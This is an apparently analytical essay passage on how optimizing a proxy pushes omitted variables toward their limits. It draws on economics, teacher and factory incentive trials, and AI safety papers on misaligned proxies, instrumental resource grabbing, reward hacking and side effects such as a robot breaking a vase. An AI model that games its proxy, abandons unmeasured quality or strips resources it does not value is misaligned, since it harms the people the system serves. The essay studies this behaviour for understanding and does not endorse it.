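Suppose the supply is 50 units, and a draft plan gives 45 to the crops and 5 to the wetland. Moving one unit from the wetland to the crops leaves the total unchanged, so the new plan is feasible, and it raises revenue from 3,375 to 3,404, so the draft wasn't the best plan. The same swap improves any plan that leaves water in the wetland while the crops could still earn more with it. This is an *exchange argument*, which finds a feasible trade that improves a choice and so shows that the choice wasn't optimal.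 It works however much good the water does in the wetland, because the revenue formula doesn't include that benefit.

### The solved example and the price of water

Revenue, 120x − x², rises to 3,600 at x = 60 and then falls because too much water harms the crop. So the exchange argument rules out every plan with x below 60 and y above 0. Which plans remain depends on the size of the supply, W.

With W = 50, the crops can't get 60 units, so the wetland gets nothing. The only optimal plan is x = 50 and y = 0, with revenue of 3,500. With W = 100, the crops get 60 units and 40 remain. Revenue is 3,600 however much of the remainder the manager releases to the wetland, so y can be anything from 0 to 40.

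Economists describe the difference with a *multiplier*, or shadow price, usually written λ. It is the rate at which the objective improves as a constraint loosens. At W = 50, extra water would go to the crops, where revenue rises at a rate of 120 − 2x = 20, so λ = 20. (This rate applies to small changes. A whole extra unit earns 19, and losing one costs 21.) At W = 100, extra water earns nothing, so λ = 0.

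The standard method for constrained problems uses λ to fold the constraint into the objective:

120x − x² − λ(x + y − W).

This expression contains the term −λy, even though revenue doesn't include y, so the wetland's water has an implicit price of 20 per unit when W = 50. In general, the implicit price of an omitted variable is λ times the amount of the resource each unit of it uses. If half the water leaked away before reaching the wetland, each unit that arrived would use two units of supply and cost 40. The earlier surcharge on black paint worked in much the same way, except that the manager had to write it into the objective.

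| Revenue | Supply W | Crops x | Wetland y | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120x − x² | 100 | 60 | Anything from 0 to 40 | 0 |
| 120x − x² | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 120x − x² | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 5x | Any | W | 0 | 5 |

When W = 60, an exact maximizer still leaves the wetland no water, even though λ = 0. An extra unit of water would earn nothing, but giving the wetland y units reduces revenue by y². That loss is tiny when y is small, but it is zero only at y = 0, so the maximizer sets y to 0. A positive λ is sufficient for the wetland to lose all its water, but not necessary.

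The size of λ matters more if the manager isn't an exact maximizer. A manager who accepts any plan within 1% of the best revenue could give the wetland up to 6 units when W = 60, but only about 1.6 when W = 50. If each unit of water on the crops always earned 5, as in the last row, the manager could give the wetland at most 0.6 units when W = 60.

### Four conditions for losing everything

The exchange needs four conditions, and the wetland can keep some water if any one of them fails.

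- *The omitted variable uses the resource.* If a separate spring fed the wetland, its water would be as irrelevant to revenue as the paint.
- *The resource can serve the objective.* If 10 of the 50 units were too salty for crops, the manager would gain nothing by keeping them from the wetland, and y could be anything from 0 to 10.
- *The resource is scarce.* Suppose the pump can deliver only 40 units to the fields. With W = 50 the crops could still earn more with extra water, but the pump is now what limits them. Again y can be anything from 0 to 10.
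- *The objective is not yet satisfied.* With W = 100 the crops reach their peak at 60 units, and further water would only reduce revenue.

A larger supply therefore helps the wetland only if extra water eventually stops adding revenue. If each unit always earns 5, the wetland gets nothing even from a supply of a million units. A manager who maximizes revenue exactly also leaves it nothing if revenue is log(1 + x), which grows more and more slowly but never stops growing. But the last units then add so little revenue that a manager content with 99% of the maximum could give the wetland about an eighth of the million units.

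The exchange can also push a variable to the top of its range, if the variable supplies the resource instead of using it. Suppose W is 20 and the manager can take up to 30 units, free of charge, from a neighbour's well. The best plan takes all 30, and the neighbour's loss appears nowhere in the revenue formula. (A variable that helps the objective up to a point and competes with it after that can settle somewhere in the middle.)

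The floor also determines how much the wetland can lose. If the manager could pump up to 10 units out of the wetland, the best plan at W = 50 would be to pump out all 10, giving the crops 60 units.

### A theorem for any number of variables

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of them. A state s is feasible if a cost function satisfies C(s) ≤ 0 and every attribute is at or above its own lower bound. The robot moves the world continuously through feasible states, and in the long run the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

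They assume that C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, and that the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute it includes. Their first theorem states that if the world settles at a state s*, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there.

The proof is the exchange argument again, which Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, spells out in more detail:

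1. Suppose some omitted attribute k is above its lower bound at s*.
2. Lower k slightly. The proxy doesn't change, but the cost strictly falls, so the state now has some room below the limit.
3. Because C is continuous, the robot can use that room to raise an included attribute j by a small amount.
4. The result is feasible and has a higher proxy value than s*. So s* didn't maximize the proxy, and the world could not have settled there.

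The assumption about C couples the attributes, because every omitted attribute uses some of the budget and any spare budget can increase any included attribute. The assumption about the proxy means that the robot always gains from more of an included attribute. Together, the two assumptions make the budget scarce, since the robot could use any slack to raise the proxy.

The theorem doesn't apply to the paint, because changing the shade doesn't change the cost. It also doesn't apply to revenue of 120x − x², which stops rising at x = 60, which is why the wetland could keep its water at W = 100. It does apply to revenue of 5x. So the theorem describes what happens to omitted variables when they compete for a budget with an objective that keeps rising as more of the budget goes to it. It doesn't establish whether most of the things people care about are like that. Its assumption that cost is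 strictly increasing also excludes free improvements, such as cleaner air from a cheaper power station.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

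Suppose all four attributes start at 5 and have lower bounds of 0. Their squares add up to 100, and their total of 20 is the highest possible. The robot maximizes the proxy by raising the two attributes it includes to √50, or about 7.07, and lowering the other two to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1. In the simulation that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, true utility rises at first but ends below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

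The last part of the sacrifice, cutting diversity and well-being from 1 each to 0, removes much more value than it adds to the proxy. At 1 each, they would use only 2 of the 100 units of budget. The other two attributes could still reach 7 each, so the proxy would be 14.0, just 1% below its maximum, and true utility would be 16. A proxy maximizer gives up those two units of value for 0.14 of proxy because it makes any change that raises the proxy, however small the gain.

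The theorem also explains how a correlation can disappear under optimization. Suppose a region has many farms with water supplies between 20 and 60 units, and each sends a fifth of its water to a wetland. The farms with the highest revenue also have the wettest wetlands, because both depend on the supply. Picking the highest-earning farm therefore picks one with a wet wetland, much as best-of-n sampling raised a correlated variable. But if that farm's manager then maximizes its revenue, its wetland dries out. Neth points out more generally that driving omitted features to their minimum could account for correlations that vanish this way.

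### Taking resources from a place the agent doesn't value

An omitted variable can be the state of an entire region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent in a universe of separate regions. The agent can act in each region, and its actions in one may consume or produce resources that it can use in another. Its utility is a sum over the regions' final states.

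They call the agent indifferent to a region if its utility doesn't depend on the region's state. The region is then an omitted variable, but the agent isn't necessarily indifferent to it in the stricter sense used for the paint and the wetland. If we fix the region in its original state, the agent may do worse even after optimizing everything else, because it has lost a source of materials.

Two of their theorems correspond to different rows of the farm's table. The first concerns a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in the region that always returns at least the resources it uses and yields new ones at some step. If the agent can carry one out alongside an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. Another strategy may do equally well while leaving the region alone, as with the wetland at W = 100. The second theorem adds the assumption that the resources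 allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, in which case every optimal strategy takes some.

An agent that took a single unit and left the rest would still satisfy the second theorem, which only requires it to take "some". Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore use a toy example called the Bit Universe to show that an agent would strip a region almost completely.

Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it permanently into X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent tries to get as many 1s as possible in the regions it values, but it gives no weight to region h. If the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in h.

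To see why, suppose a strategy leaves two bits in h unburned. There is always a better one. If a 0 remains outside h, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains outside h, the agent must have burned a bit in a region it values, since h alone didn't provide enough energy for all the flips. It could have burned one of the two bits in h instead, and burned the other to set the spared bit to 1 if it was a 0.

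The requirement of at least m zeros elsewhere keeps energy scarce. Suppose h has 100 bits but the other regions have only 10 zeros. The agent then needs only 10 units of energy to reach its maximum utility, so it must burn at least 10 bits in h, but burning more doesn't change its utility. The example also assumes that burning a bit always yields more energy than it takes to reach it. If some bits took more energy to reach than they yielded, the agent would have no reason to burn them.

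### When a small weight isn't enough

Adding the wetland to the objective does not protect it if its weight is below the implicit price of 5. Suppose the manager maximizes 5x + 4y, so that a unit of water is worth 5 on the crops and 4 in the wetland. Moving a unit from the wetland to the crops still gains 1, so the wetland gets nothing at any W.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a similar result for regions. If an agent values a region's best state over its worst by at most Δu, and the region's resources would add more than Δu elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes some of those resources.

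The same arithmetic applies to effort. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of a task's quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. They build on a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom of workers whose jobs include several tasks. An unmeasured aspect keeps a fraction 1 − g of its true weight, where g lies between 0 and 1 and describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designers' real aims, shapes the agent's behaviour. (Wang and Huang write this gap as λ and the multiplier on the effort budget as μ.) At the agent's optimum, every aspect satisfies

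weighted gain from a little more effort ≤ μ,

with equality if the aspect gets any effort. If even the first bit of effort on an aspect would gain less than μ, the aspect gets none. Wang and Huang describe such aspects as ones the agent "entirely abandons".

For example, suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally important aspects of quality, each of which improves by log(1 + e) with e units of effort. The evaluators measure the first aspect at its true weight and don't measure the second. The designers want 5 units to go to each. At g = 0.5, the agent puts 7 units into the first and 3 into the second. Once g reaches 10/11, about 0.91, the agent puts nothing into the second, although that aspect still has about 9% of its true weight in the agent's objective.

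The result depends on how productive the first bit of effort is. If the marginal return at zero effort is infinite, as with √e in place of log(1 + e), every aspect with positive weight gets some effort, and only an aspect with a weight of exactly zero gets none. Wang and Huang's main theorem is therefore about underinvestment, which can occur without effort on any aspect falling to zero.

Cross and colleagues show that even a proxy that rewards every attribute can lead an optimizer to sacrifice one of them completely. They extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that increase with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. For any point on the edge of a bounded feasible set where raising one attribute would mean lowering another, some proxy of this kind has its maximum at that point. In their example, an agent running a restaurant values both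 the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some such proxies, the agent maximizes the proxy by buying the cheapest ingredients, serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction completely.

The paper shows that such proxies can exist, but doesn't estimate how many there are or how often training would produce one. The result does mean that a variable's extreme value is poor evidence that the designers forgot it, since they may have included it with too little weight.

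### Whether the minimum makes the world worse

Nothing so far shows that people lose overall when an omitted variable reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the outcome in their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal". In Neth's example, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximizing the proxy drives x to 0, which also maximizes true utility, because each unit of budget adds twice as much utility when it goes to y.

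On the farm, leaving the wetland dry is a mistake only if people value its water at more than λ, the amount the crops earn from their last unit of water. Suppose the supply is 50, so that λ is 20. If people value each unit of water in the wetland at 10, a dry wetland is the right choice even when its value to them is counted. If they value each unit at 30, the best plan is x = 45 and y = 5, worth 3,525 in total, compared with 3,500 for the plan that maximizes revenue. Maximizing revenue then loses less than 1% of the total value, even though it leaves the wetland with no water instead of 5 units.

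Neth's main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Both are at least 0, and the feasible states satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy instead gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25.

Maximizing the proxy makes the world slightly better if it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, but considerably worse if it started at (3, 3), with a total of 6. The omitted feature ends at the same extreme in both cases.

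Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is meant to identify when the loss is serious. It assumes that going far enough in any direction always makes a state either infeasible or worse than any given level of utility. Under that assumption, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Neth's example shows how a low minimum leads to this loss. When beauty (y) is 0, it uses only 1 of the 20 units of budget, so giving up another unit of beauty adds at most about 0.07 units of happiness, but a proxy maximizer still makes the trade. If y could fall to −10, the total would drop from 4.25 to about −5.7.

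Neth calls this condition Compactness and argues that it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floor may not be low. The example meets the condition, yet the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off than it began. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with a function that ranks every state in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The robot still reaches the same state, and people still prefer (3, 3) to it, but Compactness no longer holds.

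He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't reach the best feasible state, because by the first theorem it puts all the omitted features at their minimum. The farm meets this condition if the wetland's water is worth 30 a unit, but not if it is worth 10. Neth's two-feature example also meets it, even when the world starts at (2, 2) and the proxy does some good. So Minimal Balance guarantees that the result is worse than the best feasible state, but people may still be better off than before.

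*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted feature start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the start. When it holds, maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than if the optimizer had done nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets the condition because no feasible state with y = 0 has a total above 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) doesn't.

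Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for much of what people care about. He gives the example of a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. The department might gain from publishing a few more papers of slightly less significance. But he argues that if the significance of its papers fell to the minimum, no number of them would make up for it.

However, a more capable optimizer may enlarge the feasible set, and Actual Balance can then fail. If new technology raised the budget in Neth's example from 20 to 100, maximizing happiness alone would give a total of about 6.63, slightly better than the start at (3, 3). That total would still be far below the 11.3 that the larger budget allows, so Minimal Balance would still hold.

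That rescue works only because true utility adds the two features together, so enough happiness can make up for having no beauty. If true utility were their product, x × y, every state with y = 0 would be worth 0, and a world that started with some of each would end up worse off however large the budget became.

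## When coupling moves an ignored variable but stops short of the extreme

The wetland dried out in the earlier example because water released there earned the farm nothing. Suppose now that the wetland shelters bees that pollinate the crops, so that releasing y units adds 40y − y² to revenue. The total becomes

120x − x² + 40y − y².

The manager still wants only money and places no value on the wetland itself. (Since y now appears in the revenue formula, one could object that it is no longer an omitted variable. But the manager could equally write the objective as R, the farm's takings, and list the formula as a constraint on R. Then y is missing from the objective again, and the best plan is the same.)

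With 50 units of water, the best plan is x = 45 and y = 5. At that point a little more water is worth 30 per unit in either place, so shifting water in either direction loses money. Revenue is 3,550, compared with 3,500 if the manager gives the wetland either nothing or 10 units. Every unit the wetland gets is still one the crops lose, yet the best plan gives the wetland 5 of a possible 50 units. This is an *interior solution*, an optimum at which a variable lies strictly inside its range.

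The wetland may get no water even though it is useful. The first unit released there earns about 40, so the wetland gets some only if the last unit given to the crops earns less than that.

| Supply W | Crops x | Wetland y | Value of a little more water, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 30 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

The last row also differs from the earlier example in how much choice the manager has. Without the bees, a supply of 100 let the manager release anything from 0 to 40 units. With them, the manager must release exactly 20, because a wetter wetland would flood the bees out, and the other 20 units stay in the reservoir. So this kind of coupling can move a variable away from its extreme, and it can also determine a value that would otherwise be arbitrary.

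Both outcomes depend on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the crops earned a steady 5 per unit of water and the wetland earned y²/10, because a few bees achieve little and a large colony achieves a lot. With 40 units of water, the manager would give everything to the crops, earning 200 instead of 160. With 60 units, everything would go to the wetland, earning 360 instead of 300. Splitting the water is never best, because if moving some of it from one use to the other raises revenue, moving more raises revenue further. The wetland can still add to revenue, but it gets either all of the water or none.

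### Inputs nobody charges for

The manager emptied the neighbour's free well because it held only 30 units and the crops could have used 40. If the well held 100 units, and we leave the bees aside, a manager with 20 units of supply would take 40 and stop, because revenue peaks when the crops have 60 units. The other 60 units would stay in the well, even though the manager's objective gives no weight to the neighbour's interests in either case.

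Unregulated pollution follows the same pattern. Suppose the farm dries its grain by burning straw, which is free, and that making s tonnes of smoke adds 40s − s² to profit. More heat dries the grain faster, but beyond 20 tonnes of smoke the grain starts to scorch. The manager has enough straw to make 100 tonnes of smoke but stops at 20, because burning more would reduce profit.

If each tonne does 10 worth of damage to the people downwind, the best amount for everyone combined is 15 tonnes. The manager therefore makes 5 tonnes too much, which costs the farm and its neighbours 25 in total. A charge of 10 per tonne would bring the smoke down to 15 tonnes, and a charge of 40 would end it. Leaving the smoke unpriced has the same effect as a charge of zero, which gives the manager no reason to want smoke.

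If profit kept rising with every tonne of smoke, the manager would burn all the straw, just as crops that always earn 5 per unit get all the water.

### A worker paid for one of two tasks

An employer who pays for only some of a worker's tasks also leaves variables out of the objective. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a private cost, and whose pay depends on what the employer can measure. Wang and Huang adapted this model for AI agents. The 1991 paper gives the example of a teacher paid according to pupils' scores on a test of basic skills. The test doesn't measure curiosity or creative thinking, and critics of test-based pay feared that teachers would sacrifice both.

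A small version shows what the fear depends on. Let t₁ be effort on the paid task and t₂ effort on the unpaid one, and let the worker's cost be

½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + γ(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1).

With no bonus, the worker puts an effort of 1 into each task, since that level is the least burdensome. The number γ, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If γ is positive, extra effort on one task makes extra effort on the other more tiring, and economists call the tasks *substitutes*. If γ is negative, extra effort on one makes the other easier, and the tasks are *complements*.

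The employer pays b for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂. The worker adds effort to each task until its marginal cost equals its marginal pay:

(t₁ − 1) + γ(t₂ − 1) = b

(t₂ − 1) + γ(t₁ − 1) = 0.

The second equation gives t₂ − 1 = −γ(t₁ − 1), so unpaid effort moves by −γ times the change in paid effort. Substituting this into the first equation yields

t₁ = 1 + b/(1 − γ²) and t₂ = 1 − γb/(1 − γ²),

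as long as t₂ doesn't come out negative. If it does, the worker puts nothing into the unpaid task.

| γ | Paid effort at b = 0.6 | Unpaid effort at b = 0.6 | Pay rate b at which unpaid effort reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | Never |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.21 |

The same bonus can therefore raise unpaid effort, leave it unchanged, cut it by 40% or eliminate it. At γ = 0.5, the employer would have to pay two and a half times as much per unit to reduce unpaid effort to zero.

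The pay scheme leaves out t₂, but the worker maximizes pay minus cost, and the cost depends on t₂. That dependence produces the intermediate values of t₂. A worker who maximized pay alone, with no cost and no limit on total effort, would be indifferent to t₂, as the manager was to the paint. If that worker had a fixed number of hours to divide between the tasks, t₂ would fall to zero, as the wetland's water did.

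They also come from the 1s in the cost formula, which reflect Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that people do some work without extra pay and may even enjoy it up to a point. If we drop this assumption by replacing each (t − 1) with t, a worker with no bonus does nothing. At b = 0.6, effort on the unpaid task is then zero for any γ of 0 or more, and 0.4 at γ = −0.5. A worker with no interest of their own in the unpaid task does it only to the extent that it makes the paid one easier.

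Much of the 1991 paper concerns the limiting case γ = 1, in which the cost depends only on total effort. With no bonus, the worker is then indifferent to how a total effort of 2 is divided. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the worker breaks this tie by following the employer's wishes. Any positive bonus removes the tie and sends unpaid effort to zero.

They use this case to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. If courtesy and attention to detail cannot be measured, and the job is worthless without them, a homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where clients can set and check quality standards more easily.

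At less extreme values of γ, an employer can protect the unpaid task by weakening the bonus instead of abolishing it. Halving b to 0.3 at γ = 0.5 brings unpaid effort back from 0.6 to 0.8. If the tasks are complements, the employer can instead raise the bonus, because a larger bonus for the measured task also improves the unmeasured one. So the critics of test-based pay were right if teaching for the test competes with the rest of teaching rather than helping it, but we can't determine from the theory which is true of a real school.

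### Teachers in India and Kenya

Tested and untested subjects improved together in a randomized trial of teacher bonuses in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports the trial, which covered 300 government-run rural primary schools. One hundred schools offered teachers a bonus for raising their own pupils' maths and language scores, another 100 offered a bonus for raising those scores across the whole school, and the remaining 100 offered no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

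After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. The researchers also tested science and social studies, which had no effect on anyone's pay, and the teachers knew this. Pupils in the bonus schools were ahead there as well, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. (A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.)

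The trial suggests that the coupling was in the pupils, much as the farm's was in the bees, and not in the teachers' effort, where a negative γ would mean that maths lessons made science lessons easier to teach. When Muralidharan and Sundararaman controlled for how much each pupil had improved in maths and language, the bonus had almost no remaining effect (−0.05 standard deviations in science, which was only weakly significant, and +0.01 in social studies). They conclude that the schools did nothing different in the unpaid subjects. Children who had become better at reading and arithmetic did better in other lessons as a result.

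Teachers may also have had effort to spare. A national survey that the paper cites found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonus didn't improve attendance, but the teachers who turned up taught more, and more effectively. If teachers have that much spare effort, maths can improve without science getting worse, for the same reason that the wetland could keep some water in a wet year.

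In a Kenyan trial, the unrewarded outcomes barely changed. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools. A charity chose 50 of them at random for a two-year prize scheme. Teachers in the winning schools received goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. The prizes depended on the average score in government exams, and any pupil who missed an exam counted as having done very badly.

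By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that determined the prizes. About two-thirds of this came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams. On an exam unconnected to the prizes, the estimated difference was +0.02 or −0.02 standard deviations, depending on whether the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. Dropout rates, teacher attendance and homework didn't change detectably either, but head teachers in the prize schools reported more exam preparation sessions.

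These sessions usually took place in the evenings, at weekends or during holidays. That may be why ordinary teaching didn't suffer, since the extra work hardly competed with it for time. In the two-task model, γ would be close to zero.

The Kenyan estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter, though. The standard error on the adjusted figure is 0.064, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.14 standard deviations to a rise of 0.11. The difference between the government exams and the separate one isn't statistically significant either. Glewwe and colleagues fairly note that they saw none of the harm one would expect if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes, but they could have missed a modest loss.

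### Factory workers and hidden inspectors

Both school trials measured outcomes that teachers might have expected someone to notice. Parents or the head could still complain to a teacher who neglects science. If so, the teacher has reason to care about science even though the bonus formula omits it, and the trial is a weak test of what happens to an ignored outcome.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by measuring quality in secret. Their draft covers 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS accessories. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't trace faults to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item after it left the workers' sight.

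Each worker went through a baseline period, then a bonus period and a control period in random order. In the bonus period, which typically lasted a day, workers earned extra for every unit above an hourly target. In one session, the bonus averaged about 40% of base pay. In the control period, they received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

The bonus raised output by about 16% compared with the control period. The average defect rate, as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% in the control period and 1.6% in the bonus period. The difference in defect rates between the bonus and control periods was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

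The draft gives more prominence to a 72.4% rise in defects. That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which is undefined for the quarter of worker-hours without defects, so the researchers first added one ten-millionth to every observation. They say the size of this adjustment doesn't affect their results. Still, a percentage rise is hard to interpret when so many hours have no defects. The averages are easier to interpret, and they show defects rising by about a third from a very low level. Output rose more than enough to offset the extra faulty goods.

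This is the positive γ that Holmström and Milgrom warned about, but only some of the workers showed it clearly. Among those normally paid a flat hourly rate, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate rose significantly. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not change significantly. The published version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports the same difference between the two groups.

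Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limits. If so, output and quality might have competed for their effort just as much as they did for everyone else's. In the two-task model, unpaid effort falls by γ times the rise in paid effort, so a group whose output rose one-eighth as much as the other group's should lose roughly one-eighth as much quality. A loss that small would be very hard to detect among so few workers.

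Comparison with other experiments suggests that secrecy matters. In an earlier experiment by Hossain and List at one of the five factories, managers could observe quality, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Hong and colleagues also describe a trial in which an economics journal paid its referees to report on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' writers became slightly shorter.

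### How far the unrewarded outcomes were from their floors

No unrewarded outcome reached its floor, or came near it, in the three main trials. Science and social studies scores rose in India, scores on the separate exam barely moved in Kenya, and Chinese workers under the bonus still avoided more than 98% of the mistakes they could have made. The IZA World of Labor overview *Multitasking at work* warns that employees whose firm rewards only some dimensions of performance will concentrate on those and "ignore the others". The trials don't support a claim that strong. In the two-task model, workers would ignore the unrewarded task only if the tasks were close substitutes or the bonus were large.

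The direction of the changes fits the model, but their size does little to test it. Unrewarded outcomes improved where the rewarded ones fed into them, hardly changed where the extra work happened outside normal hours, and got worse where speed and care competed for the same working time. But these explanations came after the results, and nobody measured γ in advance. Predicting how far an outcome would move requires knowing both γ and how strongly the bonus affected the worker.

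Many bonuses may be too weak to change anything much. *Financial Incentives and Performance*, a meta-analysis of economic experiments by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, found that incentives have zero or tiny effect on *rewarded* performance in the field after correcting for publication bias. If paid effort hardly changes, unpaid effort should hardly change either, even when the two are close substitutes. We therefore can't learn much from a trial with a weak bonus about what a strong one would do.

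An outcome can be far from its worst possible value even when the effort behind it is zero. Sticking a label on a plastic shell is easy, and a worker who takes no care might still get it right 98 times in 100. Hong and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes a completely careless worker would make, so the 1.6% defect rate could have come from workers who still took some care or from workers who had stopped. The rate does show that the bonus didn't push the goods themselves anywhere near the worst they could be.

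## Obstacles and by-products: what trained agents do to things their reward ignores

People bring their own habits and interests to a job, so trials with human workers can't isolate what an incentive does. Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by making actions more likely when they lead to reward. It allows a cleaner test because researchers write the reward and know what it omits. These agents' pursuit of reward can also affect ignored objects without a shared, limited resource like the farm's water supply. An object may be in the agent's way, or the task may change it as a by-product.

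### A vase in the way

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They expect the robot to knock over the vase if its reward depends only on the box.

Whether the robot breaks the vase depends on how much reward it loses by going around. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a reward of 1 after t steps counts as γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a 10-step route through the vase is worth 0.904 and a 12-step detour is worth 0.886. Keeping the vase intact therefore reduces the reward by 0.018, much as the wetland's water had an implicit price on the farm. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective like this may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest of the environment. The reward formula does leave out the vase, but the robot isn't strictly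 indifferent to it, since it can earn more reward if the vase breaks.

Now suppose both routes take 10 steps. They tie, and the vase's fate is as arbitrary as the shade of the pump house. It might depend on which route the robot happened to try first in training. Any small advantage settles the matter for an exact maximizer. If the clear route is slightly longer, the vase breaks. If the collision would slow the robot down, the vase survives. (The routes also tie if nothing makes time costly. Without discounting, 10 steps and 12 steps both earn 1, and the reward gives no reason to hit the vase.)

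Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". This is right, but a tiny advantage can equally well lead the agent to protect the vase, so we have to know whether breaking it would help or hinder the agent's task.

It is also hard to say whether a broken vase is an extreme outcome, because a vase is either intact or broken and both are ends of the range. The number of broken vases is more informative. If an office contains 100 vases and two stand on the shortest route, the robot has a reason to break those two but no reason to touch the other 98. In a dry year, by contrast, every unit of water in the wetland was worth taking.

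### Eggs, boxes and puddles

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption that the agent's objective doesn't require. Breaking a vase is a side effect if the robot bumped into it and could easily have gone round it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette isn't, because the robot can't make one otherwise.

Adding more than 0.018 to the reward for an intact vase makes the detour the better route, whereas the added reward for intact eggs would have to exceed the reward for the omelette. But needing broken eggs doesn't give the robot a reason to break as many as possible. If an omelette takes three eggs from a box of twelve, a robot that earns nothing for a second omelette has no reason to break the other nine.

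Krakovna and her colleagues tested an agent in a small simulated grid where a box blocked its way to a goal. The agent could take the shortest path by pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a longer path that left the box where the agent could still move it.

One version of the agent was penalized if it could no longer restore the starting state. It still took the shorter path. Neither path let the agent return both itself and the box to where they began, so both incurred the full penalty, and the agent chose by length. The box ended up in a corner, which is as extreme a position as the grid allows, but only because the shortest path happened to lead there. A second version was penalized for every state that it made harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Leaving the box in the corner then incurred a larger penalty, so the agent took the longer path.

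A by-product need not help or hinder the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that minimizes travel time and splashes pedestrians as it speeds through puddles. Driving fast shortens the trip and causes the splashing, but the splashing itself doesn't affect travel time.

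Let a stand for the choices that the reward depends on, and suppose they determine the by-product b, so that b = g(a). If a* is the only optimal choice, then b must equal g(a*). The earlier result about uncoupled variables doesn't apply here, because it assumed that any b could go with any a. So b is not arbitrary, but it need not be extreme either. If the quickest trip means driving at the top permitted speed, each puddle on the route produces about as big a splash as it can. But driving through extra puddles doesn't increase the reward, so the total splashing could be far below the maximum.

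### A modest target in a noisy world

In these examples the agent gains from being faster, so one might hope that a modest target, such as making 15 widgets a day, would keep the surroundings safe, since the agent can hit it without doing anything unusual.

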